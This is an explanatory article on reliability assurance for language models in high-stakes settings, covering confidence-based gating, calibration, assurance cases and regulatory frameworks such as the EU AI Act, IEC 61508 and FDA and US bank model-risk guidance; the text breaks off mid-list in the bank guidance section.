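# Reliability assurance and confidence-based gating for language models in high-stakes use

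## Reliability, confidence and the two kinds of gate

Reliability assurance is the practice of giving good grounds for believing that a system will do its job correctly often enough for a particular use. Engineers developed it for systems such as flight controls and nuclear shutdown systems. The same need now arises with large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce answers, summaries and decisions in ordinary language. Such a model may audit patient records or answer billing disputes, and some of its outputs will be wrong. Where a wrong output can do serious harm, somebody has to decide whether to use the system at all, and which of its outputs can be used without a person checking them first.

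Decisions about individual outputs often use confidence-based gating. The system gives each output a number meant to show how likely it is to be correct. A rule lets the output through if the number is high enough and otherwise sends it to a person. Several of the main terms used to describe this method have more than one established meaning.

### Reliability, accuracy and capability

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly on a case from the stated use, under stated conditions. Older engineering definitions are similar. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the definition from an international standard, under which an item is reliable if it can perform as required, without failure, for a set period under set conditions. A reliability figure is incomplete without the use and conditions it applies to.

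The use matters because the same software can be reliable for one person and unreliable for another. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes this point from traditional software engineering, where an assessor starts from the operational profile, meaning which requests and conditions occur in use and how often. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running, on average. Fixing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, whereas fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Counting bugs, or wrong answers on a set of deliberately hard questions, therefore gives little idea of how often a user will meet a failure.

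The same effect appears with language models. Zhao reports an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Based on those scores, the same model would succeed on about 84% of a user's cases if four in five resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, but on only about 62% if the proportions are reversed.

Average accuracy, the share of test cases that a system gets right, estimates reliability only if the test cases resemble the system's actual use and the scoring matches what the user needs. Capability, by contrast, is the range and difficulty of the tasks that a system can manage at all. A model that solves a very hard problem on one attempt in five is capable of solving it but not reliable at it.

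Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw this distinction for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same kind of task from one that fails at random at the same rate, although a user can plan around the first. It also counts a harmless formatting error the same as deleting files. The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks for consistency, robustness, predictability and severity of failures, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They define reliability more broadly than the probability of success, so even an agent that fails a task on every attempt gets full marks for consistency of outcome. Their measures help explain why a success rate might not hold up in practice, but they don't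 replace measuring it.

### Two meanings of confidence

A confidence score applies to a single output. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version, in which models assign a probability to each candidate answer in a list and the score is the probability of the answer they choose. Other systems state their confidence as part of the answer. In the clinical-audit task that *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses as its running example, an agent reads a patient's record, returns a verdict (for instance, on whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan) and states how confident it is. In both cases, the score is the model's own estimate and can be wrong.

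A confidence level applies to a claim about a whole system. In a hypothetical rule from Zhao, assessors accept a version of a customer-support model only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure, per billing conversation, is below 2.5%. The 2.5% is the limit set for the service. The 95% means that if the assessors repeated the whole test many times with fresh samples of conversations, the bound would be at or above the true failure probability at least 95% of the time. A bigger test usually improves the evidence by bringing the bound closer to the true probability, but it doesn't change the service customers get.

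Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also use "95% confident" to describe a degree of belief, meaning an estimated 5% chance that the system still contains faults after all the checks. This is also confidence in a claim about a system, though it does not come from a sampling procedure. Both kinds of confidence are unrelated to the 0.95 that a model attaches to an answer.

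Assurance here means giving grounds for justified confidence that a claim about a system is true. The usual way to set out these grounds is an assurance case, a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It starts from evidence such as test results and builds up through smaller claims to the main one. Bloomfield and Rushby explain why test results are seldom enough on their own when the stakes are very high. Showing by testing alone that an aircraft system fails critically no more than once in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years of operation. The remaining confidence has to come from an argument about how the system works, which is much harder to make for machine-learning systems because their inner workings are opaque.

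### A gate for the system and a gate for each case

A release gate is a decision about whether a whole system may go into use. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes an automated one for software built on language models. If a new version meets its threshold on all five quality measures, the pipeline promotes it. If any measure falls below a critical line, for example 70% of its target, the pipeline rejects the version at once. A narrow miss puts the release on hold until engineers have looked at it. Release gates for high-stakes uses involve more judgement. NIST advises basing the decision to deploy on an assessment of risks, impacts, costs and benefits in context, and the law also requires evidence for some uses. Many organisations start by giving a model a risk rating for a particular use, which determines the evidence and controls they will require.

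A per-case gate is a rule that runs on every case after release and either accepts the output or sends it to a person for review. The most common form compares the confidence score with a fixed threshold. Coverage is the share of cases the gate accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, a model gets 900 right. Of all 1,000 answers, 700 pass the threshold, and 21 of those are wrong. Coverage is 70%, and selective risk is 21 out of 700, or 3%. The other 300 cases go to reviewers, who reach a correct result in 95% of them (the reviewer success rate).

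| | Cases | Model right | Model wrong | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without review | 700 | 679 | 21 | 679 |
| Sent to a reviewer | 300 | 221 | 79 | 285 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 964 |

The whole system, model and gate and reviewers together, is right on 96.4% of cases. Chatrath and colleagues write the same sum as a formula, in which coverage times the accuracy of accepted answers is added to the review share times the reviewer success rate:

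0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.964

The result depends heavily on the reviewers. If they approved whatever the model had written, 221 of their 300 cases would be right and the system would be back at 90%, despite the 300 reviews. At a reviewer success rate of 80%, the system reaches 91.9%. To reach 95% overall, the reviewers must get at least 271 of the 300 right, a little over 90%. Chatrath and colleagues recommend publishing such a break-even figure because it lets an organisation check its assumption about people. They also warn that the cases a gate sends to review are not a random sample and may be harder than average, so a success rate from ordinary work may not apply to them.

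The per-case gate becomes a condition of the release gate when an organisation approves the system only together with its threshold and reviewers. In the procedure Chatrath and colleagues describe, evaluators choose the threshold on one set of cases, freeze it, and then test the complete arrangement on cases that played no part in the choice. This statistical test, called qualification, checks whether the system with its gate and reviewers meets a reliability target. To pass, the lower confidence bound on reliability must exceed the target, not just the average. If the 1,000 cases above were such a test, with every outcome observed and the cases independent, the 95% lower bound would be about 95.3%. The system would qualify at a target of 95% but fail at 96%, even though it scored 96.4%. If the reviewers' 95% were assumed rather than observed, the system could qualify only on condition that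 the assumption holds.

A gate that runs on the model's own confidence score takes its signal from the component it has to check, and no choice of threshold removes this weakness. Such a gate falls short of the design Bloomfield and Rushby favour, in which simpler, conventionally engineered components guard the AI component so that safety depends as little as possible on the AI behaving well.

### Calibration and discrimination

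Whether a per-case gate works depends on the quality of the scores, which can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Calibration is agreement between confidence scores and actual success rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.80 are right. Suppose the 700 accepted answers have an average score of 0.99. The model got 97% of them right, so it is overconfident there by two percentage points. Suppose also that the other 300 answers have an average score of 0.80, and 73.7% of them are right. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size. For these two groups, it is about 3.3%. Allahyar and colleagues at the AI company Fastino Labs report 2.0% for one of their models on hidden test questions. That is low, but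 it is an average over the benchmark's mix of questions, and the gap could be wider for the particular cases or scores that matter to one user.

Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Its standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the example, 75% of the correct answers and 21% of the wrong ones scored above the threshold. If the score took only two values, high and low, the AUROC would be about 0.77.

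The gate is useful because its score discriminates between right and wrong answers. If the score ranked answers at random, the 700 accepted cases would contain about 70 errors instead of 21, and the whole system would be right on 91.5% of cases. A well-calibrated score may not discriminate at all. A model that gave each of the 1,000 answers a score of 0.90 would be perfectly calibrated, since 90% of them are right, but its scores would be useless for deciding which to review. Conversely, halving every score would ruin the calibration but preserve the ranking, so a gate with half the threshold would accept exactly the same cases. Poor calibration causes harm when someone treats the scores as probabilities, for instance by accepting everything above 0.97 and expecting at most 3% errors.

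Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that good discrimination doesn't guarantee a low error rate either. The error rate also depends on the threshold. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, a threshold that accepts 950 of them lets through at least 50 errors, even with a perfect ranking.

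### Controlled validation, benchmarks and the regulators' terms

Controlled analytical validation is testing under conditions set by the tester, who knows the right answers or the true error rate. Wang and colleagues defined an artificial population of scores and errors so that they could calculate the true selective risk exactly instead of estimating it from a sample. They then applied an existing method for choosing a threshold, using 25 cases and a target of at most 20% errors among accepted answers. The true error rate among accepted answers was 20.8%. The excess is small, but it proves that the method cannot guarantee its target.

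TriviaQA is a benchmark, a fixed set of quiz questions on which many systems are scored. The same method produced error rates between 19.89% and 20.23% on these questions across four models. These figures are too close to the target to establish whether the method is sound, but they show how it behaves on the outputs of real language models, which an artificial population cannot show.

Automated evaluations such as benchmarks can be run at scale and consistently across models, according to the NAAIMES (2026) best-practice document, from an international network of AI measurement bodies. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of guidance on evaluation statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy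 are more uncertain because the questions in the set are only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A hospital or a bank also needs to know whether the results apply to its own cases, and no statistical treatment of the benchmark alone will show that.

Medical-device regulators use "analytical validation" more narrowly. *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, defines it as showing that software turns input data into accurate, reliable and precise output. This includes showing that the output is repeatable and that the software meets a specification suited to its users' needs. Clinical validation separately requires showing that using the output achieves the intended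 purpose in the target population, in the context of care. The forum also requires a valid clinical association, meaning that the output corresponds to the medical condition. For software that flags kidney injury from blood tests, the association is the medical evidence that a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, indicates injury. Analytical validation would show that the software finds and computes the rise correctly and consistently. Clinical validation would show that the flag benefits patients or their doctors. Software can pass analytical validation and fail clinical validation, for example if the flag comes too late for anyone to act on it.

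The IMDRF document sets out principles for regulators to adopt and is not a regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its own version on January 7, 2026, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), but IMDRF still lists the original as final.

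## What assurance standards and laws require

Most AI laws and standards set no minimum success rate. They require an organization to choose a target, test the system against it and keep records. The main exception is IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment such as emergency shutdown systems, which predates language models and specifies numerical failure rates. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law, and NIST publishes a widely used voluntary framework. None of these has a rule on confidence scores, so an organization that wants to use a per-case gate must decide for itself what evidence would justify it.

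| Document | Force | What it fixes | Confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 (risk management) | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | A duty to test against thresholds that the provider chooses in advance | No mention |
| AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) | Same dates | A duty to make oversight possible; one number, for biometric identification only | No mention |
| AI Act, Article 15 (accuracy and robustness) | Same dates | A duty to reach an "appropriate" level and declare it | No mention |
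| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | A method for organizing the work | No rule |
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it | Numerical bands for dangerous failures, with development methods for each | No mention |

### What the AI Act demands

The AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Others are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A high-stakes use can fall outside both groups. A hospital tool that drafts summaries of patient records may be high-risk only if it counts as a medical device that needs third-party assessment, and a chatbot for billing disputes will usually not be high-risk.

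Article 9 comes closest to a statistical requirement. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. Setting the threshold beforehand stops the provider from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results.

However, the Act doesn't define "probabilistic threshold". Zhao's hypothetical limit on serious failures in a customer-support model would clearly qualify, but on the wording alone, so might a pass mark of 80% on a public benchmark, with no allowance for sampling error. An authority could object that the mark doesn't suit the system's purpose, but Article 9 sets no figure that it could cite. These thresholds also apply to tests of the system, so they differ from the cut-off that a per-case gate applies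 to each confidence score. A provider could set a demanding cut-off for its gate and never test the resulting error rate.

Article 9 also requires that the risk remaining after all precautions be acceptable, and the provider decides whether it is. For most Annex III uses, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. This assessment is the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements.

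Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The article's only numerical requirement is for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a watch list. In most cases, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

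For every other use, Article 14 doesn't set a share of cases to review or a minimum success rate for reviewers. Oversight has to fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. This seems to allow a gate that lets most outputs through unreviewed, as long as someone can monitor and stop the whole arrangement. It also leaves room for poor reviewing, because Article 14 sets no figure that could be used to detect reviewers who approved everything. Organizations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to competent, trained people. A separate duty to support staff's AI literacy was relaxed in 2026 and no longer requires any specific level.

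The European Union's *Article 15* calls for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and for consistent performance throughout a system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. This is probably the most useful provision for buyers, who can compare the declared accuracy with the system's results on their own cases.

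Under the EU AI Act's explanatory Recital 74, the appropriate level of accuracy depends on a system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The state of the art will rise as models improve, so a level that is appropriate in 2027 may be too low two years later. But it doesn't guarantee a minimum, because where the best available systems are poor at a task, only the reference to intended purpose would stop a provider from selling an equally poor one.

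Guides to the Act have had trouble turning Article 15 into checks. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define those three terms. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance. For a language model, one such disruption might be an abbreviation that only one hospital uses. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates yes-or-no items from items that need an assessment in context. The second group includes the two items that matter most for a language model in high-stakes use, which are whether the accuracy thresholds suit the use and whether the system performs reliably in real-world conditions.

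None of these articles applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses (originally August 2, 2026) and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. This exemption could matter a good deal for language models, because vendors often replace the model underneath a product, and somebody will have to decide when a new model counts as a significant design change.

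The Omnibus also affects who holds the evidence. If a company turns a general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a chatbot to assess loan applications, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give technical access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A company that changes the system anyway would have to produce its evidence without the provider's help.

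Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act may not apply in full to some regulated products. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements there. The accuracy rules for AI in a medical device could therefore end up mostly in medical-device law.

### The missing accuracy standard

EU product law usually leaves technical detail to harmonized standards. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but when a company follows one that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) included accuracy and robustness among the subjects for AI Act standards while the Act was still a proposal. Four years later, the work on accuracy has effectively restarted.

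A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC first planned a single "AI trustworthiness framework" for logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*. The committee later divided the framework into parts, with accuracy and robustness together in Part 2. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry in the Serbian standards catalog, still lists the joint Part 2 draft, with stage dates in January and May 2026.

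By July 2026, the joint draft on accuracy and robustness was gone. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, describes Part 2 as a standard on transparency and lists no general standard on accuracy or robustness among the major projects. Accuracy alone is now covered by Part 4, prEN 18229-4, which the German standards body DIN dates from August 4, 2026 on its *AI trustworthiness framework* page. None of these catalogs shows a new part for robustness. Anyone looking for the old draft could buy the wrong document, because an entry in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is still titled "Accuracy and robustness" although its abstract describes a document on transparency.

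Part 4 probably won't set a minimum score either. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry describes it as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. A standard that broad could guide how a hospital and a bank choose and report a metric, but it could hardly require the same score of both.

Other parts of the program are further along. The committee has published EN 18286, which covers the quality-management system the Act requires of providers. The earlier draft, CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025), has an annex on how the standard relates to EU legislation. CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out in May 2026 for enquiry, when national standards bodies comment on a draft, and so did the logging part, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Providers can already follow a European standard on how to organize their quality work,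 but not one on how accurate a system should be or how to demonstrate that accuracy.

The Omnibus gives late standards as one reason why complying with the Act has been more burdensome than expected. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it has followed harmonized standards. For high-risk AI, the amended Act allows this only if harmonized standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, cover all the requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy. Until such standards or specifications cover accuracy, manufacturers can't use that route.

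### International standards and NIST

The main international committee on AI standards, run jointly by the standards organizations ISO and IEC, had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more. The Luxembourg data sheet lists several of the most relevant ones as still under development:

- the ISO/IEC 42119 series, on testing AI
- ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating the accuracy of natural language processing systems, a category that includes language models
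- the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, on functional safety and AI
- ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight

The best-known published standard is ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, which covers an organization's management system for AI. An auditor can certify a company against it. The certificate is evidence that the company has policies, responsibilities and review procedures for its AI, but not of how often a particular model is right.

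Functional safety is the part of engineering concerned with equipment whose correct operation keeps people safe. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technologies into three classes by how well existing functional-safety standards apply to them. In the easiest class, engineers can apply the standards as they are. In the middle class, they can't fully apply the standards but can identify other methods that make up the difference. In the hardest class, they can't identify such methods either. A large language model that made safety decisions on its own would probably belong in the hardest class, because nobody can specify and inspect its behavior in the way the standards require.

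NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other qualities of trustworthy AI. A system is valid if there is objective evidence that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Under the framework, an organization should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, measure its performance under conditions similar to deployment, and document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which it was developed. The framework sets no pass mark and expressly leaves the level of tolerable risk to the organization.

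NIST's 2024 companion document on generative AI advises organizations not to extrapolate from narrow or anecdotal assessments. Benchmark scores are easy to extrapolate from in this way, and NIST's February 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics partly addresses the problem. NIST now offers fairly detailed help with reporting a test result but leaves each organization to decide how good the result must be. US guidance for banks and the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on the credibility of AI models likewise tie the amount of evidence to the risk instead of setting a fixed number.

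### Failure rates in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 applies to electrical and electronic systems that perform a safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels, each with a range of permitted failure rates. The standard limits the chance of failure per use for functions needed no more than about once a year, and the chance of failure per hour for functions in frequent or continuous use.

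| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per demand (rarely needed functions) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

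Under the standard, engineers work out the level from the hazard, not from the type of machine. Suppose the pressure in a tank would become dangerous once every 10 years, and the plant can tolerate a rupture no more than once in 5,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in 500 demands, which puts it at level 2. Someone still has to decide that one rupture in 5,000 years is tolerable, but the required failure rate then follows by arithmetic, and an outside assessor can check it.

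Language models look very weak on this scale. In the earlier example, the model, gate and reviewers together got 3.6% of cases wrong. At 1,000 cases a day, that is 36 errors a day, or 1.5 an hour. The weakest band for frequent use allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Even if only one error in a thousand were dangerous, the system's rate of dangerous failures would be 150 times that limit. This comparison is rough because IEC 61508 covers functions that protect people from physical harm, and a wrong summary often harms nobody. Still, it shows why engineers in this tradition would not use a language model as the last safeguard.

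The numbers in IEC 61508 also matter less for software than the table suggests. Hardware wears out at random, and engineers can estimate its failure rate from experience with similar parts. Software fails because of design faults, which produce the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur. The standard therefore deals with software mainly through development methods, which become stricter at higher levels. For software design, it advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

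In civil aviation, regulators stated the acceptable risk in words, and engineers could derive a numerical failure rate from it. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operating life of all airplanes of one type. For a modern type, that is 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a limit of roughly one failure in a billion hours. Article 15's "appropriate level" provides no comparable basis for deriving a rate.

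### How an assurance case is built

Testing alone can't establish failure rates as low as aviation's, and establishing even modest rates depends on assumptions that test results don't show. An assurance case sets out these assumptions so that others can examine them. Developers start by identifying hazards, the circumstances that could lead to harm. They remove or reduce each hazard, write down what the system must do to stay safe, and collect evidence that it does.

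Bloomfield and Rushby divide the technical part of this work into three checks. The specification must satisfy the safety requirements, the finished system must match the specification, and anything in the system that doesn't derive from the requirements must have no unacceptable effect. Language models do badly on all three. Nobody can write a complete specification of a good summary, so assessors have little to check the model against. The last check is even harder because a general-purpose model can do many things a hospital never asked for, such as offering its own diagnosis.

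The following hypothetical case concerns a tool that drafts a summary of each patient's hospital stay for the family doctor. A confidence gate sends doubtful drafts to a pharmacist. The main claim is that at most 1 in 500 summaries this hospital sends out contains a medication error that could seriously harm the patient.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A. The list of errors that count as harmful is complete enough. | A hazard analysis by doctors and pharmacists, checked against the hospital's past incident reports |
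| B. The model, gate and pharmacists together stay within 1 in 500 on this hospital's records. | A test on 1,500 summaries from records not used for tuning, with no harmful error found |
| C. No summary goes out with a drug or dose that conflicts with the prescribing record. | Code review and tests of a conventional program that compares the two |
| D. Conditions in use stay the same as in the test. | A fixed model version, a new test after any change, and an audit of 100 summaries a month |

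The argument connects these claims to the main one. If the list covers the errors that matter (A), the whole arrangement met the target on typical records (B), and nothing relevant has changed since (D), then the target should hold in use. C is a simple guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and it adds protection in case the test missed something.

The model's confidence scores matter only through B, where the test includes the gate that uses them. The table doesn't list the scores themselves as evidence. If a developer offered good calibration on a benchmark instead of B, the argument would have a gap, because the main claim is about this hospital's summaries after review.

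Bloomfield and Rushby want critics to attack such a case, and to accept it only when no serious doubt remains. A critic would have several doubts about this one. With no errors in 1,500 summaries, the 95% upper bound is only just below 1 in 500, so the system would have failed the test with a single harmful error. The pharmacists may also have reviewed more carefully than usual because they knew about the test. The monthly audit in D is weak because, at the permitted error rate, checking 100 summaries a month would find about one harmful error every five months. If the true rate doubled, the hospital might not notice for a long time.

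The reasoning in an assurance case can also justify stronger predictions from test results. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that when engineers already have good reason to think a system has no dangerous faults, a period without failures supports a prediction of failure-free operation for about ten times as long. Otherwise, it supports only an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. They doubt that AI components justify the longer prediction, so the hospital's case depends heavily on its test.

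Assurance cases are a method, so whoever writes the case sets the number in its main claim. England's National Health Service (NHS) has long required them for health software under two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organizations that use the software. A summary tool that falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category could still need an assurance case in the NHS.

### Who should set the number

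There are good reasons for a general law not to set a minimum success rate. An error in a drug dose does far more harm than an error in a draft letter, so a single minimum would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. A model's success rate also depends on the mix of cases it gets, so a legal minimum would mean little unless the law specified that mix. Once a law named a metric, providers would have a reason to improve their score on it whether or not users benefited.

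These reasons support setting a different target for each use, but they don't show that the provider should set it. The provider has an obvious interest in a target that its product already meets, and customers may be unable to push back. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organizations that use their systems. These organizations often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks.

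What counts as acceptable also depends partly on the public, who may not accept a system just because it does better than people do now. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a former head of Volkswagen, Herbert Diess, who thought that even a tenfold improvement on human drivers would not be enough for self-driving cars. Germany had about 3,200 road deaths a year, and in Diess's view 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Testing the cars could not have produced that judgement. Patients might feel the same way about a summary tool that made fewer mistakes than tired doctors.

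In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reached a similar view about the most advanced AI models. The report, published on November 18, lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds, which the committee thinks the government should decide, with accountability to Parliament. Another is the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models, but it relies on voluntary cooperation and cannot make a company act when their assessments differ. The committee was more concerned with dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control than with routine errors, but the AI Act leaves the same two gaps for most Annex III uses, where the provider both judges the remaining risk and carries out the assessment.

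The two gaps are also connected, because without a threshold an independent assessor can confirm that a company ran its tests properly but not that the system is good enough. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from September 2025, focuses on the assessors, with plans for a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and an £11 million innovation fund. Better assessors would help, but they would still lack a threshold to judge systems against.

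IEC 61508 suggests a workable compromise, in which the tolerable risk is set for each use, but on a common scale and explicitly enough for an outsider to challenge. The AI Act does part of this by requiring thresholds to be set in advance and accuracy levels to be declared. A regulator or professional body for each sector could go further by publishing target rates for particular errors, such as harmful medication errors in discharge summaries, and the statistical confidence needed to show that a system meets them.

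The largest AI developers in the United States have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Their dates for control standards are in the following January, so outside checks may arrive before the standards do.

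## Risk ratings that decide whether a system is deployed

Where the law sets no minimum success rate, an organization has to decide how much evidence a system needs before release. A risk rating is meant to help it require more evidence for riskier systems. Demanding aviation-style proof for every drafting tool would prevent almost all releases, while checking every system lightly would eventually let a dangerous one through.

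The procedure starts with a description of what the model will do and who will act on its output. Assessors grade how much the decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The grade determines which tests and controls they require. After reviewing the results, they approve, restrict or refuse the system. Most published schemes explain the grading in detail but are vague about the evidence each grade requires, although this evidence determines how good a system has to be.

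### The FDA's credibility framework

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's role and any other evidence that bears on the question.
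3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Assessors determine model risk by grading model influence and decision consequence separately, then combining the two grades in a matrix. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is the seriousness of the harm a wrong decision could cause, and the agency recommends considering both the likelihood and severity of that harm.

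In the first of the FDA's two hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so participants in earlier trials all stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home. Influence is high because the model's output alone determines who goes home. Consequence is also high because a participant might have the reaction far from treatment. The model risk is therefore high.

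In the second example, a model checks images of every vial of an injectable drug for the correct fill volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, so the model's influence is low and model risk is medium.

A company can therefore lower its risk rating without improving the model, by adding an independent check. This doesn't lower the consequence grade, because the FDA wants consequence graded without regard to how the company uses the model. Rewarding independent checks makes sense, but the influence grade in the vial example looks too low. Measuring a sample would catch a fault that affected a whole batch, but it could easily miss a single underfilled vial that the model had passed.

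Higher model risk brings stricter acceptance criteria and more disclosure. For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask, for example, how the company kept test data separate from development data, and it wants confidence intervals with all performance estimates. If people work with the model, the evaluation should cover how well they perform together. The FDA doesn't give a success rate for any grade, and neither example goes beyond step 3.

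If the evidence falls short, the company can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls, or change the modeling approach. The last option is to reject or revise the context of use. A failed assessment is therefore more likely to lead to changes than to end the project.

The framework is nonbinding. It is still a draft, according to the FDA's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and a mid-2026 listing in Drug Discovery News. The idea of matching evidence to risk has spread anyway. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published principles that include "proportionate validation" based on context of use and model risk.

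Further FDA guidance may be slow to arrive. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that the agency's drug center has added software assurance for AI in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations to its plans for the year. But Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner and the chief AI officer have both left, making the pace of the agency's AI work uncertain. The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority.

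### US bank guidance

US bank regulators have managed model risk for longer. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 in April 2011. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces it to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had relied, without enough independent challenge, on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under extreme stress.

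On April 17, 2026, regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It uses three factors to assess a model:

- **Inherent risk** comes from the model itself, including its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its inputs.
- **Exposure** is how much the output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can measure it by the size of the loan portfolio affected, for example.
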